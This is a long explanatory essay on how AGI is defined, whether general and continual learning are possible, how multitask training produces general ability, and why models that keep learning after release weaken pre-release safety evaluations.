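# Whether AGI would generalise across tasks and keep learning, and what that means for oversight

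## What general learning and continual learning mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or can learn to do, most of the mental work that people do, though definitions differ on how much of that work and how well. Narrow AI is more limited, like a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. People often combine two ideas about AGI: that a system becomes general by training on a great many different tasks, and that it would keep learning after release, picking up skills from the people and problems it meets. But many narrow systems learn every day, and a very broad system might never learn anything new after release. The language models of 2026 are broad, but their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, normally stop changing before release.

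### How developers train, freeze, test and release a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The error, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. The training algorithm works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International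 AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as accounting questions with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the basic version of reinforcement learning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). The model may take thousands of steps to reach a solution, and the solution's score is then used as the training signal for every step.

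In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, describes the cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing a model means no longer changing its weights. The developer saves a copy, called a checkpoint. Testers in the company, and sometimes in a government institute, examine it, and the same checkpoint goes into the product. Customers use the model as part of a system, in which a harness (the software around the model) supplies tools and selects the information the model receives at each step. GPT-5, for example, was a model, and ChatGPT was the system that OpenAI built around it and other models.

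A model's knowledge cutoff is one visible sign that it is frozen. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June, so the model depends on its user or a search tool for anything later. Developers update their models in batches: they collect feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in. A model doesn't train and serve users at the same time. Barez adds that outsiders have little information about how often companies make these swaps.

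Large models do not keep the lessons of their millions of daily conversations, partly because retraining a model after every session would cost far too much. Fine-tuning a model on a handful of recent exchanges also tends to weaken its general abilities, as *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out. Updating the weights on every piece of user feedback would be a security risk too, because people with bad intentions could easily train the model to behave badly. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) gives the example of users making a model racist.

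### Three steps of generalisation

Developers want models that can generalise, not just reproduce their training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet informally defined generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those met before. A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible position does not generalise, because no position is new to it. Above that, Chollet distinguished degrees of generalisation, which can be summarised as three levels of increasing difficulty.

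The easiest form of generalisation is handling new examples of a known task. For example, a program trained on many labelled photographs of cats and dogs can sort new ones, and a bookkeeping program can process this month's invoice from a regular supplier. Chollet called this local generalisation and wrote that machine learning had been concerned with it since the 1950s.

New tasks of a known kind are harder. Chollet's example is a household robot that can enter a kitchen it has never been in and make a cup of coffee. The coffee machine, cupboards and mugs are all different, and the robot's designers could not have listed every arrangement in advance, but making coffee is still a familiar kind of task. An office equivalent might be filling in a tax form from a country whose forms were not in the training data.

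The hardest tasks are unfamiliar ones, which share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. In 2019 Chollet could name only humans, and possibly some other intelligent species, as systems that handle a wide range of such tasks.

It also matters whether a task is new only to the system or also to its developers, a distinction Chollet draws. Developers who know what an exam looks like can build in the relevant knowledge or generate thousands of practice questions. Their system then passes the exam by answering questions it has never processed, although people did much of the adapting.

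Researchers often can't tell which step a success belongs to when a model was pretrained on a large part of the internet. They can control this in small experiments. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, used six-by-six puzzles in the style of Sudoku. Every row and column must contain each number once, and each "world" adds two to four further rules from a pool of 49. They trained small networks (about 1.1 million weights) on 500 worlds. One version received the extra rules as a short symbolic description, while another received two solved grids and had to infer the rules from them.

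On new puzzles from familiar worlds, the network with descriptions solved 99% and the network with examples 95%. New combinations of familiar rules made almost no difference to either. When the puzzles paired rules that had never occurred together in training, the network with descriptions fell to 68% and the one with examples to 82%. The hardest puzzles used a rule absent from training, some of whose component parts had never occurred together either. The network with examples solved 65% of these and the one with descriptions 35%, which is worse than the 52% solved by a network given no information about the rules. Gangloff and Hůla's explanation is that the network had come to depend on the descriptions, because a network that always gets a correct description never has to infer rules from the grid.

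All but the first of these tests used new tasks of a known kind, the middle step, and accuracy on them ranged from nearly perfect to worse than useless. So a claim that a system "generalises to new tasks" means little unless we know what was new about the tasks. The experiment tested only one family of tiny networks, so it is weak evidence about large language models.

### Four levels of continual learning

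The puzzle network that worked from solved grids took rules from its input and applied them, but its weights stayed fixed and it kept nothing for the next puzzle. Whether this counts as learning depends partly on how the word is used, which is unsettled. Researchers traditionally treated continual learning as the problem of avoiding catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) recounts that history and then adopts a more demanding aim, that competence should increase over time. Barez uses "continual learning" only for changes to the weights, while *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also includes lasting changes to the harness around a model, such as stored notes.

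*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) uses "continual learning" most broadly, to cover any means by which a released system adapts automatically to experience, even within one conversation. It distinguishes four levels by what changes, the lowest being the frozen system, which does not adapt at all. A session here is one continuous exchange held in one context window, which is the text and other input that a model can take into account at once.

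| Level | What adapts | How long it lasts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not at all | A translation box that treats each sentence separately |
| In-context | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | A chatbot that keeps its answers short after one request to do so |
| Storage-based | Notes or files outside the model | Across sessions, until an edit or deletion | A chatbot's memory feature that brings up a user's nut allergy a week later |
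| Parameter-based | The weights, or other settings of the system | Across sessions, until further changes to the weights | A spam filter that retrains on the messages its users mark as junk |

Pacchiardi and colleagues also express this mathematically. Let x be the input, and let z(s,t) be the system's internal state after turn t of session s, which includes its weights, context window and stored notes. The system draws its output from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system, the state stays at its release value, z(0,0), so the same question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. In-context learning changes the state from turn to turn, but the state resets when the session ends. Storage-based learning carries the notes into the next session and leaves the weights unchanged. Parameter-based learning changes the weights as well.

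Pacchiardi and colleagues leave out one-off events, such as a customer's decision to fine-tune a model or a company's release of a new version. These change what people use, but somebody has to decide on each one.

Suppose a firm uses an office assistant built on a language model. The firm books any laptop under €1,000 as an expense in the month of purchase and treats more expensive ones as assets that lose value over three years. Other firms use different thresholds, and the model could not have learned this firm's threshold from its training. When a clerk submits an invoice for a €900 laptop, the assistant books it as an asset, and the clerk corrects the mistake.

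If the assistant is frozen in the strict sense, it treats the correction as an isolated query and retains nothing from it, even for the next question. It makes the same mistake on the next laptop invoice unless the clerk retypes the rule, which has to be done with every request, and colleagues notice no change in the assistant.

With in-context learning, the correction stays in the context window, and the assistant books the rest of the afternoon's laptops correctly. When the clerk closes the session, the correction is lost, and the assistant makes the same error the next day. A colleague at the next desk, working in a separate session, never benefits from the correction. A wrong correction also disappears when the session closes.

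With storage-based learning, the assistant writes a line to a file ("laptops under €1,000: expense") and the harness puts that line into the context window the next time it seems relevant, so the rule survives the session. The rule reaches everyone who shares the file, which could be the clerk alone or the whole accounts department. Sharing can also carry a rule into work it doesn't fit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes this problem in programming assistants, where a repair rule learned from one sort of bug can turn up, through a shared memory, in work on quite different bugs. The firm's note could likewise turn up when someone books a leased laptop, or does the accounts of a subsidiary with a different threshold. The head of accounts can at least open the file, read the line and delete it.

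With parameter-based learning, the system trains on the day's corrections, perhaps overnight, and the rule goes into the weights, where it survives the session without a written note. It then reaches everybody whose assistant runs on those weights. If the firm has its own copy, that means everybody at the firm. If the developer pools the lessons of all its customers in one model, it may include a company across the country whose limit is €500. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that both storage and weight changes can work user by user or centrally. A rule in the weights also can't be removed by deleting a line. Barez writes that a harmful document can be removed from a store, but nobody yet has a reliable way to cut a harmful pattern out of the weights.

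Real products mix these levels. In general-purpose systems, in-context learning and stored memory are already widely used, while Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changing weights after release as a research topic. The case is different for narrow systems, which can learn continually without being anywhere near general. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch maintenance data, covering 25 product configurations, to study models that had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the old ones. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

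### A finished system or a learner

People who talk about AGI may mean either of two things. One is a finished system that can do nearly every job from the day it appears. When Patel spoke with Sutskever, he attributed roughly this view to OpenAI's charter, describing AGI as something that can do every job a human can. The other is a learner that can do little at first but can pick up nearly anything.

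Sutskever argued for thinking of AGI as a learner rather than a finished system. By the finished standard, he said, a human being is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning for the rest. He compared the system to a very able, eager 15-year-old sent off to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job. Patel added that many instances (running copies) of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they had learned, which has no human counterpart. A learner might eventually become something like the finished system this way.

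The two pictures require different work from whoever approves the system before release. If the system is finished and its weights are frozen, the approver can list tasks and dangers, test the checkpoint against them, and expect the results to describe what customers will use until the next version, to the extent that the tests were good. A memory feature already weakens that expectation somewhat, because different customers' assistants will store different notes.

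If a system keeps learning, the same tests describe only its starting point. Barez imagines a coding assistant that shows limited ability to exploit software flaws when evaluators test it, then spends six months learning from security researchers who discuss such flaws for legitimate reasons. By then, the original report no longer describes its abilities accurately. Anyone approving such a system would need to know what it can learn from, how fast it learns, whether what it learns from one customer carries over to others, and who can halt or undo the learning. Test scores from the day of release don't provide this information. There may also be no single system to approve, since a thousand firms could each end up with an assistant taught by their own staff.

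## How AGI is defined, and whether generality is possible

Almost from the start, the term AGI has covered both systems that can already do most tasks and systems that can learn to do new ones. Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper, for systems that could take over nearly any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book described systems able "to learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* and add that people now often use the term as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI. More precise definitions exist, but they use quite different criteria, so a system could meet one and fail another.

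### Universal intelligence

The broadest definition is also the most mathematical. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, chooses the actions. It can be a program or a person, and it may base each action on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a game, puzzle or other situation that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total cannot exceed 1, and E contains every such environment that a computer could simulate.

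K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one scores 512 times as much as one that earns full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program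 that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. They chose weights that reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance over many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The choice matters because different weights can rank the same agents differently. Legg and Hutter concede that even changing the programming language used to measure complexity can alter the ranking.

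The score also can't be calculated exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. It is unclear how well people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter thought that some learning algorithms might score higher than people. Their definition places intelligence on a scale but doesn't specify what score would count as AGI.

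### Efficiency at acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet disagreed with the attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. He argued that a measure needs a stated range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He also thought it was a mistake to measure skill alone, since developers can prepare a system for any test they know in advance. For example, a program could store millions of video-game situations with a good move for each, and handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough data it could master almost any video game, but it would be no better at learning anything else.

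His real-world example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champion players found within days how to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks require. Suppose two bookkeeping systems start with the same knowledge and both reach 95% accuracy on a foreign country's tax forms, one after ten practice forms and the other after ten thousand. They are now equally skilled at the task, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. This comparison is hard to make for large language models because their prior knowledge is difficult to establish.

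### Comparisons with workers and test-takers

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns only results and doesn't specify which tasks count or who measures them. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object to equating AGI with economic value, since a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions. They cite a news report that OpenAI and Microsoft had treated AGI as AI capable of generating $100 billion in profit.

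In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a set of levels instead of a single threshold. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024) lists them as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman, and describes a separate division between narrow and general systems. Emerging AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Higher levels are measured against skilled adults. According to the writer Benjamin Todd in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), a Competent system does at least as well as half of them (the 50th percentile), and an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile. The summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts Virtuoso at the 99th percentile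 and Superhuman above everyone.

The levels distinguish systems that are general but weak from those that are strong but narrow. Scientific American pointed out, however, that the 2023 proposal did not specify the tasks, how many would make a system general, or how to establish the human comparison. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, addressed some of these gaps in March 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties, treating learning and memory separately, and propose testing each faculty with tasks that developers have not seen. The human comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a lower bar than skilled adults. They published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they note that good tests are still lacking for some faculties, including learning.

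Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they scored real systems against that definition. They took their ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed from about a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to a system's score, and 100% means AGI.

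| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

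GPT-5's largest gap is in long-term memory storage, the ability to acquire new information from recent experience and keep it, such as remembering the plot of a novel draft that a user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach a total of 90% with no long-term storage and still be badly impaired, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. The total also depends on their decision to add the scores, because multiplying them would have given GPT-5 zero.

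These numbers are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seem to be no official scores for any model released that year. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026, would do better in a good harness, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability.

Legg and Hutter raised an older objection to using human tests on machines. Such tests assume that the test-taker is not a bundle of special-purpose programs, each written for one type of question. This is a safe assumption about a person, but a machine built this way could get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly guard against this by defining tasks instead of fixed question sets, and by advising evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. But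 their examples are public, so developers still know what kinds of task to prepare for.

### Which definitions require learning after release

The definitions differ in how much learning they demand, and in whether it has to last.

| Definition | What it measures | Is learning after release necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward over all computable environments | Yes, but only within each environment |
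| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | How efficiently a system gains new skills | Yes, this is the quantity measured |
| OpenAI's charter | Performance at most economically valuable work | Only if the work demands it |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Performance against people on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Yes, as one task among many |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Yes for 100%, and it has to last |

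In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. "One" is the best guess if the coins are fair, but a good player will notice biased coins and change the guess. A model with frozen weights could do this by in-context learning, if its context window were long enough. The agent doesn't have to carry anything over to the next environment. For one version of a practical test, Legg and Hutter would reset the agent between environments so that it couldn't learn how the test generates them.

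In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a frozen version of its ability at one task. For example, the algorithm that trains a game-playing network is an intelligent system, and the finished network is a skill program. Language models blur this distinction because they can learn in context while their weights stay frozen.

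A system could meet OpenAI's definition without learning anything after release if its training had covered enough kinds of work. But if most jobs depend on facts that a worker only learns at the workplace, like the accounting firm's €1,000 threshold for laptops, the system would also have to learn after release.

Hendrycks and colleagues include almost exactly that case as a memory task, in which a system must remember a user's rules and corrections and apply them over time without a reminder. The office assistant that forgets the laptop rule overnight would fail. An assistant that saves the rule in a file might pass, but it's unclear how much credit it should get. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and document search "capability contortions", or ways of using one strength to cover for a missing ability. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps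 adjusting the model's weights.

Burnell and colleagues would presumably give the file full credit, because they assess the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge only what it accomplishes. They accept the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. There is a similar gap in how definitions treat autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues for not stating whether performing well when prompted is enough.

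### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think no system can be strictly general, and they often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem is equally likely. Similarly, without some assumption about which patterns are likely, no method of learning from examples predicts unseen cases better on average than any other.

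To see why, suppose someone finds three mushrooms, A, B and C, and wants to know whether each is poisonous, yes or no. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible labellings. If all eight are equally likely, and A and B turn out to be poisonous, only two labellings remain, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no. These are equally likely, so any guess about C is right half the time. The same is true whatever the first two labels are, so no rule for guessing C does better than a coin toss.

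Now suppose the mushrooms grew in one patch and probably belong to one species. Give the two constant labellings (all yes and all no) a probability of 0.4 each, and split the remaining 0.2 equally among the other six, at about 0.033 each. If A and B are both poisonous, the probability that C is too is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.033), or about 92%. If A and B differ, any guess about C still has a 50% chance of being right. Over all cases, guessing that C matches A and B when they agree is right about 87% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing the opposite.

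The learner has an advantage only because its assumption happens to suit the patch. In a place where three neighbouring mushrooms were never all alike, the 87% rule would be wrong every time A and B agreed. The theorem therefore allows a learner that does well on the problems people actually have, even though no learner can beat all others on every possible set of problems.

Legg and Hutter replied in 2007 that the theorem doesn't apply to universal intelligence because its weights are not equal. (The mushroom example favours simple patterns too, since "all the same" has a very short description.) They allowed that some broader theorem might limit every computable agent, but knew of none. Chollet makes the related argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the tasks that matter in it are nothing like an even sample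 of all possible problems.

### Whether people are general

The dispute became public in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that we only seem general to ourselves. His main example, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025), was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they don't have the memory to search through many possible lines of play.

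LeCun and three colleagues developed the argument in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They write that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards. They argue that evolution made people very good at learning things that mattered for survival and poor at much else, and that people tend not to notice what they can't do.

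Chollet had already collected some evidence for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. People are also nearly helpless with four-dimensional puzzles. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, including in places where humans did not evolve, but can't survive on Venus. He concludes that human intelligence is general "only in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms.

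Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, because they are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any computer can. The Decoder also quotes his answer about chess, that it's amazing humans could invent the game at all, as well as science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

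Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real brains have finite memory, time and attention. They don't think it is obvious that a brain is roughly a Turing machine, but even if it is, they argue, it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A rough calculation supports them. With 50 yes/no features, there are 2^50 possible objects, about a thousand trillion, and 2^(2^50) ways of labelling them all yes or no. A memory of a trillion bits has only 2^(10^12) possible states, so the share of labellings it could store is practically zero.

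But nearly all of those labellings are patternless, like long random strings, and nobody needs to learn them. The count proves that people are not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed they were. His own argument is weak because it allows unlimited time and memory, which makes the standard too easy to meet. A program that tries every possible solution would also succeed eventually, and Legg and Hutter noted that success in the very long run may take little intelligence. It is more interesting to compare how much systems can learn with the resources they really have.

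### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

That is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues propose to measure. They want to replace the concept of AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure how fast it acquires new skills. They reject fixed lists of abilities because the number of possible skills has no limit. A test of what a system can do today would therefore not show whether it is SAI.

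The proposal fits a learner better than OpenAI's definition does, but it has problems. How fast a system learns depends on the tasks, and by the no-free-lunch theorem no learner is best when all possible tasks count equally, so some tasks have to count for more. Goldfeder and colleagues use the word "useful" to pick these out but leave open what makes a task useful, suggesting economic value or social agreement as possibilities. Unlike Chollet's definition, their speed measure as stated does not correct for prior knowledge and experience, so a system might score well on a skill because its training included something very similar.

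SAI is also a very demanding standard, because a system would have to be able to surpass people at everything they do. Hendrycks and colleagues only require a system to match a well-educated adult on ten abilities. SAI is therefore more general, in the ordinary sense of the word, than several of the definitions it is meant to replace.

### Which disagreements are about words

The dispute over whether people are general is mostly about what "general" means. Hassabis agrees that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can learn a remarkable range of things. Nothing is general in the sense of being able to learn anything computable with realistic resources. If "general" means about as broad as a person, then people are general by definition, and the question is whether machines can be too.

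Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name for a whole field's goal matters, because believing that humans are general encourages researchers to imitate people. This is a reasonable argument about what to build, but it doesn't affect what a machine could learn. The choice of words can also have legal effects. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI, so a law that used the term would have to choose one.

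Other disagreements are factual, such as whether a single broad system can match specialists with similar resources. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that it can't. They point to AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures because it was designed and trained for that task, and to cases where training a model on several tasks at once made it worse at some of them. They also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but a system can reuse what it learns across tasks with a common structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. They also accept that a broad system might keep up with specialists by containing specialised parts, and that users would still see it as one system.

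The other factual question is how quickly a system can learn things unlike its training, with limited data, time and memory. LeCun doubts that language models will ever do this well enough, while Hassabis is more optimistic about current AI models. The theorem doesn't settle their disagreement, because it averages over problems that nobody will ever meet. The comparison with Turing machines doesn't settle it either, because Turing machines have no limits on time or memory.

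## How training on many different tasks can produce general ability

Whether one broad system can keep up with specialists depends largely on how much its tasks have in common. When tasks overlap, the system can learn the common part once and perhaps also use it for tasks it was not trained on.

### How tasks share a network

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives handwriting recognition as a simple example. Telling each letter from every other character is a separate task. People write at different slants and sizes, so a program that first corrects for these will do better on all the letters. An engineer could program that correction, but Baxter wanted to know when a network could learn it from the tasks themselves.

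In his network, all the tasks share layers that turn the pixels of an image into a short list of numbers, called features. Each task has its own output unit, which uses its own weights to combine the features and output yes or no. When the network misjudges a letter, the training algorithm adjusts that letter's output weights and the shared weights, so mistakes on every letter change the same shared weights. If a change to the shared weights helps with A but hurts most other letters, later training steps tend to reverse it. A change that corrects for slant lowers the error on every letter, so changes of that kind accumulate.

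To add a new character, the developer can leave the shared layers unchanged and train one more output unit. If there are 50 features, the new unit has 51 weights to fit (one per feature and a constant), while the shared layers may contain hundreds of thousands.

Pretraining a language model works in a similar way, although nobody divides the text into tasks and nearly all the weights are shared. Being able to add, for example, helps a model predict the next token in an invoice, a recipe and a football league table, so training on each of those texts pushes the weights towards addition.

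### How much data sharing can save

Baxter proved that a network of this kind can learn n related tasks from about a + b/n examples per task. The number a is how many examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures how complicated the possible features are, which is roughly the number of weights in the shared layers. The formula leaves out constant factors and the effect of demanding higher accuracy, so it describes how the examples needed per task decrease as n grows, but can't give an exact count.

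Suppose a is 100 and b is 10,000.

| Number of related tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 110,000 |

Learning a hundred tasks separately would take 1,010,000 examples, about fifty times as many as learning them together. Adding more tasks would reduce the number of examples needed per task only a little further, because each task still needs 100 of its own.

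The saving also depends on how much the tasks share. If they have no common features, b/n drops out of the formula and the hundredth task needs as many examples as the first. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, and a network might need fewer. But Baxter also proved that, in the worst case, roughly this many are necessary for a simplified type of network whose units output only yes or no.

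The more important result for generality is that once the network has good features, a new task needs only about *a* examples, or 100 in this case. This assumes that the new task comes from the same probability distribution over tasks as the training tasks. Features that suit handwritten letters will probably suit a handwritten symbol the network has never processed, but there is no reason to expect them to help with share prices. The no-free-lunch theorem makes some assumption like this unavoidable.

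Even within the family, the guarantee covers only the average error. If the average error on new tasks is 2%, at most one task in ten can have an error of 20% or more, but the network could still do very badly on those tasks.

The guarantee for new tasks also requires about b training tasks, which is 10,000 in the example, so the hundred tasks that reduced the examples needed to 200 per task would be far too few. In practice, far fewer tasks than the theory requires seem to be enough. Baxter describes an experiment in which a network learned features from 400 Japanese characters, and the features then worked for about 2,600 characters it had not been trained on. The features contained several hundred thousand weights, so the theory would have required several hundred thousand training characters. He suggests that his analysis of the number of tasks may be too pessimistic.

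### Learning a method instead of the answers

Baxter's network needs a new output unit trained for each new task. Language models can often learn a new task without this step, from a few examples in the context window. Varied training is one way to produce that ability. A model trained on a handful of tasks can store a solution to each, but with enough tasks it may do better to use a general method for working out what the task is.

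Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many tasks this takes in a very simple setting. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, like the prices of eight goods. The model received up to 16 "receipts", each giving the quantity of every good and a slightly inaccurate total, and had to predict each total from the receipts before it. (Unlike in a shop, prices and quantities could be negative.) The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on different numbers of price lists, then tested them on lists not used in training.

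Two strategies work well for this problem, and they are easiest to compare with a single good. Suppose the only prices in training were 1 and 4, and a new good has a true price of 2. The receipts show a total of 2.1 for one unit and 3.9 for two. A model that stores the training prices would find that 1 fits these receipts far better than 4, so it would predict a total of 3 for three units.

The other strategy is ridge regression, which estimates the price directly. It multiplies each quantity by its total, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the squared quantities plus a term for the noise (0.25 in the experiment). This gives (1 × 2.1 + 2 × 3.9) / (1 + 4 + 0.25), or about 1.89, so it predicts about 5.7 for three units, when the right answer is 6. But if the true price had been 1 or 4, the stored prices would have given the better prediction. Since training uses only the stored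 lists, it rewards memorisation.

When trained on up to about 64 price lists, the transformers behaved as if they had memorised the lists, doing as well as possible on those and poorly on new ones. As the number of training lists rose, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and with enough lists they handled new ones about as well as any method could.

Raventós and colleagues varied the amount of training while keeping the lists the same, and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Just below the threshold, extra training made the model rely more on the stored lists and do worse on new ones. Above it, extra training made the model better at new lists. This is surprising because storing the lists would still have given a lower training error. The researchers suspect that something in the training process favours the more general solution, but they did not establish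 what.

More data therefore cannot replace more variety. A developer with a few thousand price lists could double the number of receipts for each and end up with a less general model.

The threshold varies with the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the number of goods doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. That increase is modest compared with the growth in the range of possible price lists, which is exponential in the number of goods. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 lists, presumably because it had less room to store them.

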